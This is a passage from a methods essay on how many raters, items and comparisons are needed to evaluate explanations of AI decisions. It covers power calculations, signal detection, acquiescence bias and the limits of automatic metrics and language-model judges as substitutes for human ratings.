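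These intervals account only for chance differences in who was sampled. They are calculated as if researchers drew raters at random from the people they want to know about, which almost never happens. If the raters are the researchers' friends, or students standing in for loan applicants, the true rate among applicants could easily lie outside the interval. Recruiting more of the same raters would narrow the interval but not correct the mismatch. Suh and colleagues noticed that many of the papers they read had recruited college students.

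### Comparing experts with novices

If eight out of ten novices call a bank's explanation sufficient but only four out of ten credit officers do, the gap is 40 percentage points. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. It treats the 12 yes answers and eight no answers as if they had been shuffled among all 20 people. There are 125,970 ways to choose which 12 people say yes, and novices give eight or more of the yes answers in 10,695 of them, or 8.5%. Counting equally uneven results in the other direction doubles this to 17%, so p is 0.17.

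A 95% interval for the difference between the groups, calculated by combining their Wilson intervals, runs from about −2 to 67 points, so the credit officers might be much stricter than the novices or no stricter at all. A finding of "no significant difference between experts and novices" from such data therefore doesn't show that the groups agree.

With ten people in each group, only very large differences are statistically significant. Ten yes answers in one group and five in the other would differ significantly (p = 0.03), as would nine and three, but nine and four would not. If the true rates were 80% for novices and 60% for experts, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 6% of the time.

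The chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups that each give one yes/no answer per person, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For rates of 80% and 60%, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 80 people per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

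Showing that two rates are nearly the same takes even more people. If both rates are about 80%, a study needs about 275 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 10 points.

Some recent studies calculated their sample size in advance. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) needed 53 people in each of six conditions, or 318 in total, to detect a medium-sized effect, and recruited 320. Baer and colleagues, who varied how much of the true region a coloured band covered, aimed for 50 people per group, enough for 80% power to detect an 8.6-point difference in how accurately people predicted the AI's decisions.

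Baer and colleagues could detect such a small difference because each person made 20 predictions, which produced a fairly precise score. With only one yes/no answer per person, the same test with groups of 50 could have detected only differences of about 22 percentage points or more, such as 60% against 82%.

### A hundred answers from ten people

Collecting more answers from each rater is cheaper than finding more raters, but each extra answer adds less information. Raters differ in strictness, so a rater's first few answers partly predict the rest. If ten people each judge ten explanations, their 100 answers therefore provide less information than 100 answers from 100 different people.

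The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. When *k* raters each give *m* answers, it is

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same rater. It is 0 if knowing one answer says nothing about another, and 1 if each rater always gives the same answer. With a correlation of 0.3, the 100 answers are worth 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 27.

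Suppose ten people give ten answers each, and 80 of the 100 answers are yes. Treating the answers as independent gives a Wilson interval from 71% to 87%. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is only about 27, and the interval widens to 62% to 91%. More answers from the same ten people would add little, because even if each judged a thousand explanations, the effective sample size would stay below 10 / 0.3, or about 33.

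*ScholarEval* (2025), a study of a system that evaluates research ideas, uses a mixed-effects model because each expert judged several ideas. Such a model estimates how strict each rater is along with the difference between the systems. It makes proper use of repeated answers, but answers from ten people are still weaker evidence about raters in general than answers from 100 would be.

### The explanations are a sample too

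A survey samples explanations as well as people. Merhout and Inclezan's 12 participants read two explanations, but the conclusion was about the program's explanations in general. Asking more people about the same two would not show how people would judge a third.

Suppose the true yes rates of a program's explanations have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average rate of two randomly chosen explanations then has a standard error of 15/√2, or about 11 points, even if the whole population rates them. With 30 explanations, the standard error falls to about 3 points. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that researchers who want their conclusions to apply to other stimuli (the items that participants see) must treat the stimuli as a sample in the analysis, just as they treat participants.

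In the 17-person study, raters compared 12 pairs of explanations that six software developers had written for puzzled app users. In each pair, one explanation was written by hand and the other with a writing tool based on a language model. Fourteen raters more often preferred the explanations written with the tool, one preferred those written by hand, and two had no clear preference. Among the 15 with a preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in a thousand.

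But the tool's explanation won in only nine of the 12 pairs. If neither kind were better in general, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time, just as with the 12 people who judged the nurse schedules. The study is strong evidence that similar people would prefer the tool's version of most of these 12 explanations, but much weaker evidence that they would prefer it for most of another 12.

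In the Spotify study, the number of explanations changes the result. Users chose the human explanation 447 times and ChatGPT's 365 times. Obaidi and colleagues tested whether this differed from an even split and got a chi-squared value of 8.28 (p = 0.004). The test assumed that the 812 choices were independent, but 14 people judged each pair, and if one explanation was clearly better, most of them would choose it.

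The researchers report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16 for these choices. When there are two options, this kappa is close to the correlation between two people's answers about the same pair, so it can serve as ρ in a rough correction:

1. The divisor is 1 + 13 × 0.16, or 3.08.
2. The 812 choices are worth 812 / 3.08, or about 264 independent ones.
3. The chi-squared value falls to 8.28 / 3.08, or 2.69.
4. The p-value rises from 0.004 to about 0.10.

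Counting pairs instead of choices gives a similar result. A clear majority preferred the human explanation in 18 pairs and ChatGPT's in nine, and the other 31 pairs had no clear majority. If coin flips had decided the 27 pairs with a clear majority, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The users may well have slightly preferred the human explanations, but the evidence that this preference would extend to other explanations is weak.

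The engineers' preference for human requirements holds up better. Their kappa was 0.49, so the divisor is 4.43, which lowers the chi-squared value from 35.31 to about 8 and gives a p-value of about 0.005. Neither correction accounts for raters consistently favouring one writing style, which could weaken both results further. Obaidi and colleagues say readers should treat their statistics as indicative.

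Researchers can plan for the sampling of both raters and items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimated the power of rating studies by simulating them with different numbers of raters and items, allowing for differences among raters and among items. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compared automatic scores with average human ratings, so its sample size was the number of explanations, 25 or 30 for each dataset. That was enough to detect only strong correlations, of 0.5 or more, and having more people rate the same explanations would not have helped much.

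### Discernment and leniency

Even a precise yes rate doesn't show whether raters can tell good explanations from bad ones. To find out, researchers have to include sham explanations and count how many each rater approves.

Signal detection theory provides a way to analyse such data. It was designed for tasks in which people must pick out a signal from noise. Here, the signal is a good explanation and the noise is a sham. The hit rate, H, is the share of good explanations that a rater approves. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of shams that the rater approves. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the two formulas:

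d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is 0.84 and Z(0.9) is 1.28. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the rater tells the two kinds apart, and is 0 for a rater who can't tell them apart at all. The criterion, c, measures how much it takes for the rater to say yes. It is negative for a lenient rater and positive for a strict one.

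In an invented case, novices and credit officers judge equal numbers of good and sham explanations of loan refusals.

| | Novices | Credit officers |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanations approved | 90% | 70% |
| Sham explanations approved | 80% | 20% |
| All explanations approved | 85% | 45% |
| Explanations judged correctly | 55% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.44 | 1.37 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.06 | 0.16 |

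For the novices, d′ is 1.28 − 0.84, or 0.44. For the credit officers, it is 0.52 − (−0.84), or about 1.37. The novices approved nearly as many shams as good explanations, so their approval was weak evidence that an explanation was good. A survey that included only the good explanations would have missed this. It would have reported approval of 90% from novices and 70% from credit officers, and a researcher might have concluded that the explanations suited novices better.

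The groups differ in leniency as well as sensitivity. If the credit officers kept their sensitivity but became as lenient as the novices, they would say yes to 96% of the good explanations and 65% of the shams. Their yes rate would rise from 45% to about 80%, even though they would be no worse at telling them apart.

Benk and Miller found that the design of an AI system can shift people's leniency. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received an AI's recommendation, and others received the recommendation with an explanation and signs of how uncertain the AI was. Recommendations made people more willing to say yes. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower when the explanation and signs of uncertainty were included. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly,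 so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed the change.

Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling cases that called for a yes from cases that called for a no (sensitivity), but they were no more or less inclined to say yes (criterion), which shows that knowledge and strictness are separate. Benk and Miller conclude that a recommendation shifts experts' criterion as much as novices'. This goes somewhat further than the result, because all the participants were lay people, and knowledge could be unrelated to average leniency but still affect how far a recommendation shifts it.

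Signal detection also needs a reasonable number of answers. If a rater approves all ten good explanations, H is 1 and Z(H) is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) describes a common correction, which replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, so ten out of ten becomes 0.95. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (Son and Bolton, 2025) uses a different measure of sensitivity, A′, which runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination and stays finite when scores are perfect. In the invented case, A′ is 0.65 for the novices and 0.83 for the credit officers. Neither measure is precise for one person. For a novice who judges ten explanations of each kind, the standard error of d′ is about 0.7, which is larger than the d′ of 0.44.

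d′ also depends on how the sham explanations were made. In their study of explanations for film recommendations, Son and Bolton made the worst ones by choosing film features at random. Raters can easily reject an explanation that praises a comedy for its car chases if the comedy has none. A high d′ therefore shows only that raters can detect the kind of fault the researchers put in. For both experts and novices, d′ should be about zero when the explanations are plausible but unfaithful, because that fault isn't visible in the text.

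### People who tend to say yes

One source of leniency is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree or answer yes regardless of the question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence of it in surveys about politics and personality. One possible reason is that people assume the questionnaire's writer is an authority and don't like to contradict them. A novice who is unsure about an explanation from a university's AI system might well say yes out of politeness.

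Suppose 30% of raters say yes to anything and the rest answer honestly. If 80% of all raters say yes to "Does the letter contain everything you need?", only 50% are honest raters who think it does, which is 71% of the honest raters. Researchers can detect the automatic yeses by also asking the opposite question, "Does the letter leave out something you need?" The same 30% say yes again, along with the 20% who honestly said no to the first question. The two yes rates, 80% and 50%, add up to 130%. Each honest rater says yes to only one of the questions, so the extra 30 points come from the raters who say yes to both.

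Real data are messier, because people misread questions with negative meanings and some give inconsistent answers for other reasons. The Spotify study's design avoids the problem more simply by asking people to choose between two explanations, so there is no statement to agree with. But a choice shows only which explanation people prefer, not whether either is good enough, and it can be swayed by smooth writing. Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's explanations may have won partly because they were more fluent and professional.

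### Compared with what?

Merhout and Inclezan had no comparison condition, so it is unclear whether 75% is a good result. Perhaps 75% of people would also say that an easily understood but almost empty explanation of Zelda's day off made sense, such as "The agent chose the schedule that best fits its policies." People seem especially likely to accept poor explanations when asked yes/no questions. In the food study by Buçinca and colleagues, people said yes to about half of the explanations that rested on wrong examples or ingredients.

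A small group can sometimes be enough to show a difference between a real explanation and a sham if every rater judges both, because differences in strictness between raters cancel out. Only raters who answer differently about the two provide evidence. Suppose six of 12 raters accept the real explanation and reject the sham, none do the reverse, and the other six give the same answer to both. If the two explanations were equally acceptable, the probability that all six raters who answered differently would favor the same one would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%.

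The comparison also has to be fair. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), 12 people ranked three explanations of each claim. They put the new method first for overall quality 68% of the time, against 33% for a simple prompt, and for other qualities about twice as often or more. But two of the three explanations came from versions of the new method, so random rankings would have put one of those two first 67% of the time.

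By this measure, the new method did no better than chance on overall quality. It did somewhat better on helpfulness (73%) and on avoiding irrelevant or repetitive content (76%). In the paper, each version of the method also ranked above the simple prompt, so the new explanations may well be better, but the advantage must be much smaller than the two-to-one ratio suggests.

### Yes/no questions and graded scales

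A yes/no question doesn't record how strongly people feel. Merhout and Inclezan also asked how well people understood each explanation, on a scale from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Very well"). Nine people had said yes to each explanation, but seven chose 5 for the first and only five chose it for the second. A yes/no question could not have shown this difference, though with 12 people it could easily be due to chance.

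If people's opinions follow a bell curve, a yes/no question that splits them evenly keeps about 64% of the information about the average that exact measurements of each opinion would provide. If it splits them 80 to 20, it keeps about 49%, so researchers need about twice as many raters as they would with exact measurements to get the same precision. A five-point scale loses much less information.

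Yes/no answers also depend on what counts as a yes. Merhout and Inclezan offered a middle option, "Yes, but I had to reread it in order to understand it." If the people who chose it had been limited to yes or no and had said yes, the results would have been 92% and 100% instead of 75%. Both ways of counting are valid, but they reflect different standards of clarity.

On a graded scale, one person's 4 may be another's 5, and a bank can't tell from an average of 4.3 how many applicants failed to understand its letter. A yes/no question is better when the real decision has two options, such as whether a credit officer would send the letter as it stands. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a seminar about evaluating explanations, recommends asking people how confident they are in each answer, so that they can give a definite yes or no without hiding their doubts.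 It also recommends analysing questions separately, since some are harder than others and a total can hide this.

Asking separate questions was useful in the nurse study. Nine of the 12 people said the second explanation made sense straight away, but five said it didn't give enough information to understand the scheduler's behaviour. The Wilson interval for those five is wide, from 19% to 68%. Even 19% would be a substantial share of users, and the developers can see from the result what to work on.

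### What small groups are good for

Small groups are good at finding faults. If 30% of users would notice a problem, the chance that at least one of ten raters notices it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. With five raters, the chance is about 83%. If only 10% of users would notice the problem, ten raters have about a 65% chance of finding it. Asking a few people to comment on an early version is therefore a good use of a developer's time, but their approval rate is not worth publishing as a measure of quality.

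One of the 12 people in the nurse study wrote that the second explanation should include all the reasons for the decision instead of a note at the bottom. The note was there because the program had cut its search short, so this one comment identified the weakest part of the explanation, which the 75% approval rate did not reveal.

The calculation works only for faults that raters can notice and are willing to mention. If raters cannot tell from a letter that the model used the applicant's postcode, adding more raters will not reveal it. A lack of reported problems is also weak evidence that an explanation has no faults. When none of ten raters reports a problem, as many as 26% of users could still run into one, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) that none of the ten would report it.

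A single expert can also refute a universal claim. If a developer says that every explanation from a method contains enough for a lawyer to reach the conclusion, one explanation that clearly lacks an essential fact, as in several of the ten human-rights cases, proves the claim false. It doesn't matter how many other lawyers were asked, as long as the objection is sound and others can check it, so the expert should name the missing fact instead of just answering no. But one counterexample can't show that a method usually fails or that it fails more often than another.

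Researchers can combine several small surveys into a larger one if the surveys use the same questions and comparable explanations. Five surveys of 12 people each would provide 60 raters, and differences between the surveys would show how far the results depend on who took part. Researchers rarely do this, and Stumpf and colleagues note that there have been few replications of explainable AI studies.

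### Claims and the evidence they need

The numbers in this table assume one yes/no answer per person and raters who resemble the people the claim is about.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Users notice a problem with this explanation | About ten users who can comment freely, if at least 30% of users would notice it |
| The method doesn't always give enough information | One sound counterexample that others can check |
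| Most users find this explanation clear | At least nine yes answers out of ten, or ten out of 12 |
| Most users find the method's explanations clear | The same question about dozens of explanations chosen at random from the method's output |
| Users find this explanation better than an empty one | Ratings of both by the same people, or by two randomly assigned groups |
| Experts and novices approve at different rates | About 80 people per group to detect 80% against 60% |
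| Experts and novices approve at nearly the same rate | About 275 people per group to rule out a difference of 10 points, if both rates are near 80% |
| Experts are better than novices at telling good explanations from bad | Good and sham explanations, with d′ or a similar measure for each group |
| Users understand the explanation | Test questions with right and wrong answers |
| The explanation is faithful | Tests of the model; no number of yes answers is enough |

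## Automatic scores and language models as substitutes for raters

Recruiting hundreds of raters is expensive, and experts cost more than crowdworkers. Namazov and colleagues could afford expert judgments on only ten court cases. Automatic scores, such as the formulas for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, need no human raters. A language model can also rate explanations in place of people, and is then called a language-model judge. In a 2026 study, one model produced 138,016 ratings, while the accompanying human study had 48 participants. Developers can also rerun either substitute every time they change a method.

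To check a substitute, researchers usually score the same explanations both ways and calculate the correlation. If two measures of "quality" barely correlate, at least one of them measures something else or measures quality badly. Raters who disagree with each other also lower the correlation, because their averages contain a lot of chance variation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

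If the average ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a flawless automatic score would have a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with them. A correlation of 0.6 might then be nearly as good as possible, but 0.1 would still suggest that the automatic score is poor.

A high correlation doesn't settle the matter either, because two measures can agree by responding to the same irrelevant feature, such as length.

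### A leaderboard for question answering

Schuff and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on question-answering systems, now long out of date, that competed on the HotpotQA benchmark. Each system receives a question and parts of ten Wikipedia articles. It must answer the question and select the sentences that support the answer, which serve as the explanation. One question asked for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. A system answered correctly and selected the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari, but it left out the sentence with the desert's area and included an irrelevant one about the town's size.

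The leaderboard uses the F1 score to compare the selected sentences with those that people had marked. Half of the sentences the system selected were marked, and it found half of the marked sentences, so its F1 for the explanation was 0.5. It would have scored the same if it had found the area instead of the location, although a reader checking the answer might need the area more. Comparing explanations with a reference can also penalise good alternatives, as Jansen and colleagues found with science questions.

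Schuff and colleagues took ten real systems and made five artificial ones, including one that gave correct answers with random sentences and one that gave random answers with correct sentences. Five crowdworkers judged each system on 25 questions, 75 people in total. They rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide this, and whether it helped them understand how the system reached its answer. Afterwards they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required.

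Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, were below 0.5. Kendall's tau compares how two measures order each pair of systems. A tau of 0.5 means that they order 75% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. Each system had different raters, so differences in strictness probably lowered the correlations somewhat.

In a factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, the automatic scores for answers fell into the same group as people's ratings of whether the answers were correct. But the leaderboard's main score, which combines F1 for answers and explanations, fell into a group with no human ratings. Matching against a reference agreed with human ratings much better for answers, which are right or wrong, than for explanations.

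The main score's correlation with human ratings also declined from moderate to weak or even negative as newer systems joined the leaderboard. Schuff and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a bank scores its explanations by how often they highlight the same fields as credit officers. The score may be informative at first, but once developers train the highlighter to imitate credit officers, the score will rise even if the highlights no longer show which fields the bank's model relies on.

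The evidence for a decline is weak, though, because there were only ten real systems and each 12-month period contained a handful at most. Later systems may also have been more alike, which would lower the correlation even if the score worked as well as before.

### Seven scores for 85 counterfactuals

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compared automatic scores with lay people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals. Of these, 30 were about whether a mushroom was edible, 30 about a person's level of obesity and 25 about heart disease. About 24 people rated each counterfactual for perceived accuracy, understandability, plausibility, sufficiency of detail and satisfaction.

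The seven automatic scores measured:

- how many facts the explanation changes (sparsity);
- how large the changes are in total (proximity);
- how closely the altered case resembles real cases (closeness);
- how unrelated the changed facts are to each other (diversity);
- whether a second model also assigns the altered case to the new category (oracle score);
- how much nearer the altered case is to real cases in its new category than to those in any other (trust score);
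- how much the changed facts had mattered to the original decision, according to a standard estimation method (completeness).

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average of the five ratings, at 0.31. It accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size.

Averaging the five ratings made sense because a single factor accounted for 74% of their variation. But the accuracy question was about whether the model's decision was right, while the other four were about the explanation. People who answer all five so similarly may be reporting one overall impression.

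The results also depended on the topic. Diversity correlated negatively with some ratings of the mushroom explanations and positively with some ratings of the obesity explanations, and no score correlated significantly with ratings of the heart disease explanations. The researchers conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms. However, the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so unless the researchers reversed it in their analysis, the correlations mean the opposite. Either way, a developer who increased diversity to please one group of users could displease another.

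Combining the scores also predicted ratings poorly. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations of the seven scores, with five kinds of statistical model, to predict ratings of explanations not used to fit the models. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating. Linear models averaged −1.25, which means their squared errors were 2.25 times as large as those from guessing the average. The best kind of model averaged −0.47.

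Individual raters agreed little with each other, and the study was too small to detect moderate relationships reliably. It is much better evidence against using any of these scores as a general replacement for ratings than against a moderate relationship between the scores and ratings.

Automatic scores can also conflict with each other. In the human-rights study, the method MaRC scored higher than ISR on both normalised sufficiency and normalised comprehensiveness. But ISR did better when Namazov and colleagues removed the words each method marked as important, retrained the classifier and measured how far its performance fell.

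A third method, which uses the model's attention weights, scored 0.26 for normalised sufficiency, about the same as random passages. Yet when the classifier used only the passages this method selected, it predicted outcomes with an F1 of 0.73, close to its 0.77 with the full text. The sufficiency formula measures how confident the classifier remains in its original decision, while F1 measures how often its decisions are right. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same passages are "sufficient", depending on which measure they used.

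### Language models in place of a legal expert

A language-model judge receives an explanation, a question and a scale, and returns a rating, often with a short reason. Unlike a formula, it can respond to meaning, so it might rate a good explanation highly even if it differs from the reference.

Namazov and colleagues gave three open models, all released by 2024, the 30 sets of passages that their legal expert had judged. The models answered the same two yes/no questions, on support and sufficiency. In a second round, they also received the expert's verdicts and comments on the four other cases about the same right. The table shows each model's agreement with the expert, measured by Cohen's kappa.

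| Judge | Sufficiency | Sufficiency, with examples | Support | Support, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

Even the best result, 0.40, has a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be close to zero or quite good. Providing the expert's reasoning improved Gemma 2's result but apparently not Llama 3.1's, though differences this small could be due to chance.

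No second lawyer judged the same 30 sets, so Llama 3.1's kappa of 0.40 can't be compared with the agreement between two lawyers. The model did as well as could be expected if two lawyers would also have reached only 0.40, but badly if they would have reached 0.80. The researchers chose open models so that others could reproduce the work, and their results are weak evidence of how a stronger model would do.

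### Agreement across questions and agreement about explanations

In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, a leading model when they ran it in April 2026, to rate explanations from five methods. The model scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight questions, such as how clear the explanation was and how much it would help someone take the right next step.

As a check on GPT-5.4's ratings, 48 people rated explanations of a prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. The comparison used four text explanations and eight questions, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings. The rank correlation between the human and GPT-5.4 ratings was 0.69, but the ratings differed by 0.87 points on average.

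Much of that correlation may come from differences between the questions. In the full study, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for help with the next step. If people also rate clarity higher, the two sets of ratings will correlate even if people and the judge disagree about which explanation is clearer. An invented example with two explanations, A and B, shows how:

| | People | Judge |
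|---|---|---|
| Clarity of A | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Clarity of B | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Help with next step, A | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Help with next step, B | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The rank correlation across the four rows is 0.6, but on both questions people rank A higher and the judge ranks B higher. A developer choosing between explanations needs agreement within each question. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also report the correlations within each question, which range from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for help with the next step. But each is based on only four explanations, and two random orderings of four items match perfectly one time in 24. The researchers treat these figures as exploratory.

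GPT-5.4 also rated how closely each explanation reflected the model's real reasoning, although it had only a description of the model and could not run it. For two of the methods, SHAP and LIME, the researchers compared these ratings with a deletion test, which first removes the inputs that the explanation ranks as most important. The rank correlation was −0.13. Deletion tests have their own problems, but this result gives no reason to think the ratings measured faithfulness.

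Differences among the five explanation methods did account for an estimated 87% of the variation in the ratings. GPT-5.4's prompt named the method, so its ratings may have reflected what it had learned about each method's reputation. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same explanation under different method names.

A second judge would not necessarily reveal the problem. When Claude Opus 4.7 rated the same explanations, its faithfulness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with GPT-5.4's, even though neither could examine the models being explained. The correlation was only 0.39 for ratings of whether the explanations gave enough information to understand or judge the prediction, which both could assess from the text.

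### A shared preference for invented reasons

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) had both people and language models judge explanations of film recommendations. The recommender followed links between films. For example, it might recommend *Dark Water* to someone who had watched *Interstellar* because both are dramas. A language model wrote the explanations from prompts that included the actual link, the viewer's history, or neither.

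Fourteen language models and 216 people rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on six statements, including "I am satisfied with the explanation". The table covers the five kinds of explanation that people saw. Some prompts included an instruction to write for a lay reader or a statement that the goal was transparency.

| What the writing model received | People's average | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
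| Lay reader and transparency goal only | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Viewing history, lay reader, transparency goal | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Viewing history, lay reader | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The actual link only | 3.12 | 2.61 |

Only the explanations in the last row could include the system's reason for recommending the film, and both people and judges rated them lowest. People most liked the explanations from a prompt that had no information about the viewer's tastes or the recommender's link. When the writing model had no information about a viewer's tastes, it made them up.

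Length is part of the reason, since the explanations based on the actual link averaged a single sentence. Across the explanations that people rated, people and judges both rated longer ones higher, with rank correlations of 0.46 and 0.51. Both groups also rated harder-to-read text higher. A fairer test would have given the true explanations as much detail and polish as the invented ones. Participants were also rating recommendations based on someone else's history, and viewers might more easily notice false claims about their own.

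Larger judges tended to agree more closely with people, and the three commercial judges were small, fast versions, so stronger models might come closer to human ratings. However, a model that matched these ratings exactly would still have put the true explanations last.

The judges' ratings also varied less than people's, even for the explanations on which the judges disagreed most. For explanations based on the actual link, the average standard deviation was 1.28 among people and 0.80 among judges. A developer who used the spread of the judges' ratings to estimate how many readers would dislike an explanation would probably guess too low.

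### Simulated lay readers and experts

Some researchers ask a language model to rate explanations as a particular kind of reader. In XAI-Arena, the instructions for one of four roles began "You are an end user with no technical background" and added that this user just wanted a clear, simple explanation. In this role, GPT-5.4 rated simplicity 1.84 points lower than it did as a machine-learning developer.

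That is a large gap on a seven-point scale, but the instructions partly account for it, because they specified what each reader cares about. The comparison with people averaged the four roles, so it didn't test whether real end users and developers differ by as much. A model playing a novice still has its technical knowledge, so it has to estimate what someone without that knowledge would find difficult, much as a credit officer has to guess what applicants will understand.

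*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used separate criteria to judge explanations for lay and expert readers, without human raters. Language models wrote 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. For some explanations, the models received SHAP or LIME estimates of how much each input had affected the forecast. For the rest, they received only the forecast, the input values and the forecasting model's accuracy figures.

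Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored the explanations from 1 to 5. To get finer scores than whole numbers, the method averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If a model assigns a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5, the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5, or 4.4.

| What the writing model received | Suits lay readers | Suits experts | Accuracy |
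|---|---|---|---|
| LIME estimates | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.57 |
| SHAP estimates | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.53 |
| No estimates | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.49 |

The scores for lay readers were almost identical whether or not the writer had any estimates of which inputs had mattered. Real lay readers might react the same way, but the study included none, so it can't show whether they would. The score for experts moved in the right direction, falling slightly when the writer had no estimates.

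"Accuracy" is a misleading name for the last column. Lukassen and colleagues define it as faithfulness to the SHAP or LIME estimates, but explanations written without any estimates still averaged 4.49. Their looser description, correctly reporting whatever information the writer received, fits the scores better. An explanation can meet that standard without saying anything true about how the model made its forecast.

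DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the three models that wrote the explanations, and its explanations received the highest average score. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores to limit any favouritism, but averaging would only reduce such a bias.

### Experts' criteria applied by a model

Another approach is to ask experts what a good explanation should mention, then have a language model check for it. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) did this for seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that being over 65 increases the risk of rapid deterioration.

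The judge, GPT-5-mini, works in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It rejects claims that the input doesn't support or that don't explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and scores each group 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match or 0 for none.
4. It gives each claim the best score of any group it belongs to, then averages over all claims, counting rejected ones as 0.

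Suppose credit officers had written criteria for loans, and the four claims in a bank's letter were scored against them. The letter said that the applicant's debt is high for her income (1), that she recently changed jobs (0.5), that she applied on a Tuesday (0), and that she has missed three payments, which her file doesn't show (0). The letter's average score would be 1.5 / 4, or 0.375. Readers could see which claims lowered the score, as they couldn't from a single rating. An expert who disagrees with a criterion could also replace it.

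The experts had less influence on the criteria than the name suggests, because OpenAI's o3 drafted them from the scientific literature and the experts left about 90% unchanged. They may have agreed with the draft, but people who edit a list can also overlook what is missing from it. Six doctoral students in machine learning annotated 35 examples to check the judge's steps. The domain experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the scores, although the medical tasks required further changes to the judge's instructions.

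Explanations from six language models mostly scored between 0.63 and 0.91 in cosmology and psychology, but rarely above 0.55 for sepsis. The scores had no consistent relationship with how often the models answered correctly. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that matching expert reasoning is separate from accuracy.

T-FIX measures whether an explanation gives reasons that experts consider good, which is separate from faithfulness, or whether the model used those reasons. If the bank's model refused the applicant because of her postcode, a letter that gave this reason would score 0 under the credit officers' criteria, while one that cited her income and debt could score 1. Developers who trained a model to raise its score would teach it to give the reasons experts like, whether or not it used them.

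### What agreement with human raters would prove

If a language-model judge reliably agreed with loan applicants about which letters were clear, it could replace some surveys of applicants, because applicants are the right people to ask about clarity. But raters can't tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful, so high agreement with them on faithfulness would only show that the judge had reproduced their ratings, including their mistakes.

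Suppose 100 explanations are equally convincing but only 50 are faithful, and people approve 40 of the faithful ones and 40 of the unfaithful ones. A judge that copied these answers exactly would have a kappa of 1 with the human raters, but it would approve as many unfaithful explanations as faithful ones.

A second judge approves all the faithful explanations and rejects all the unfaithful ones. It agrees with people about the 40 faithful explanations they approved and the 10 unfaithful ones they rejected, so agreement is 50%. Since people approve 80% of the explanations and the judge approves 50%, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is also 50%, so the judge's kappa is 0. Researchers who chose judges by their agreement with people would choose the first judge over this one.

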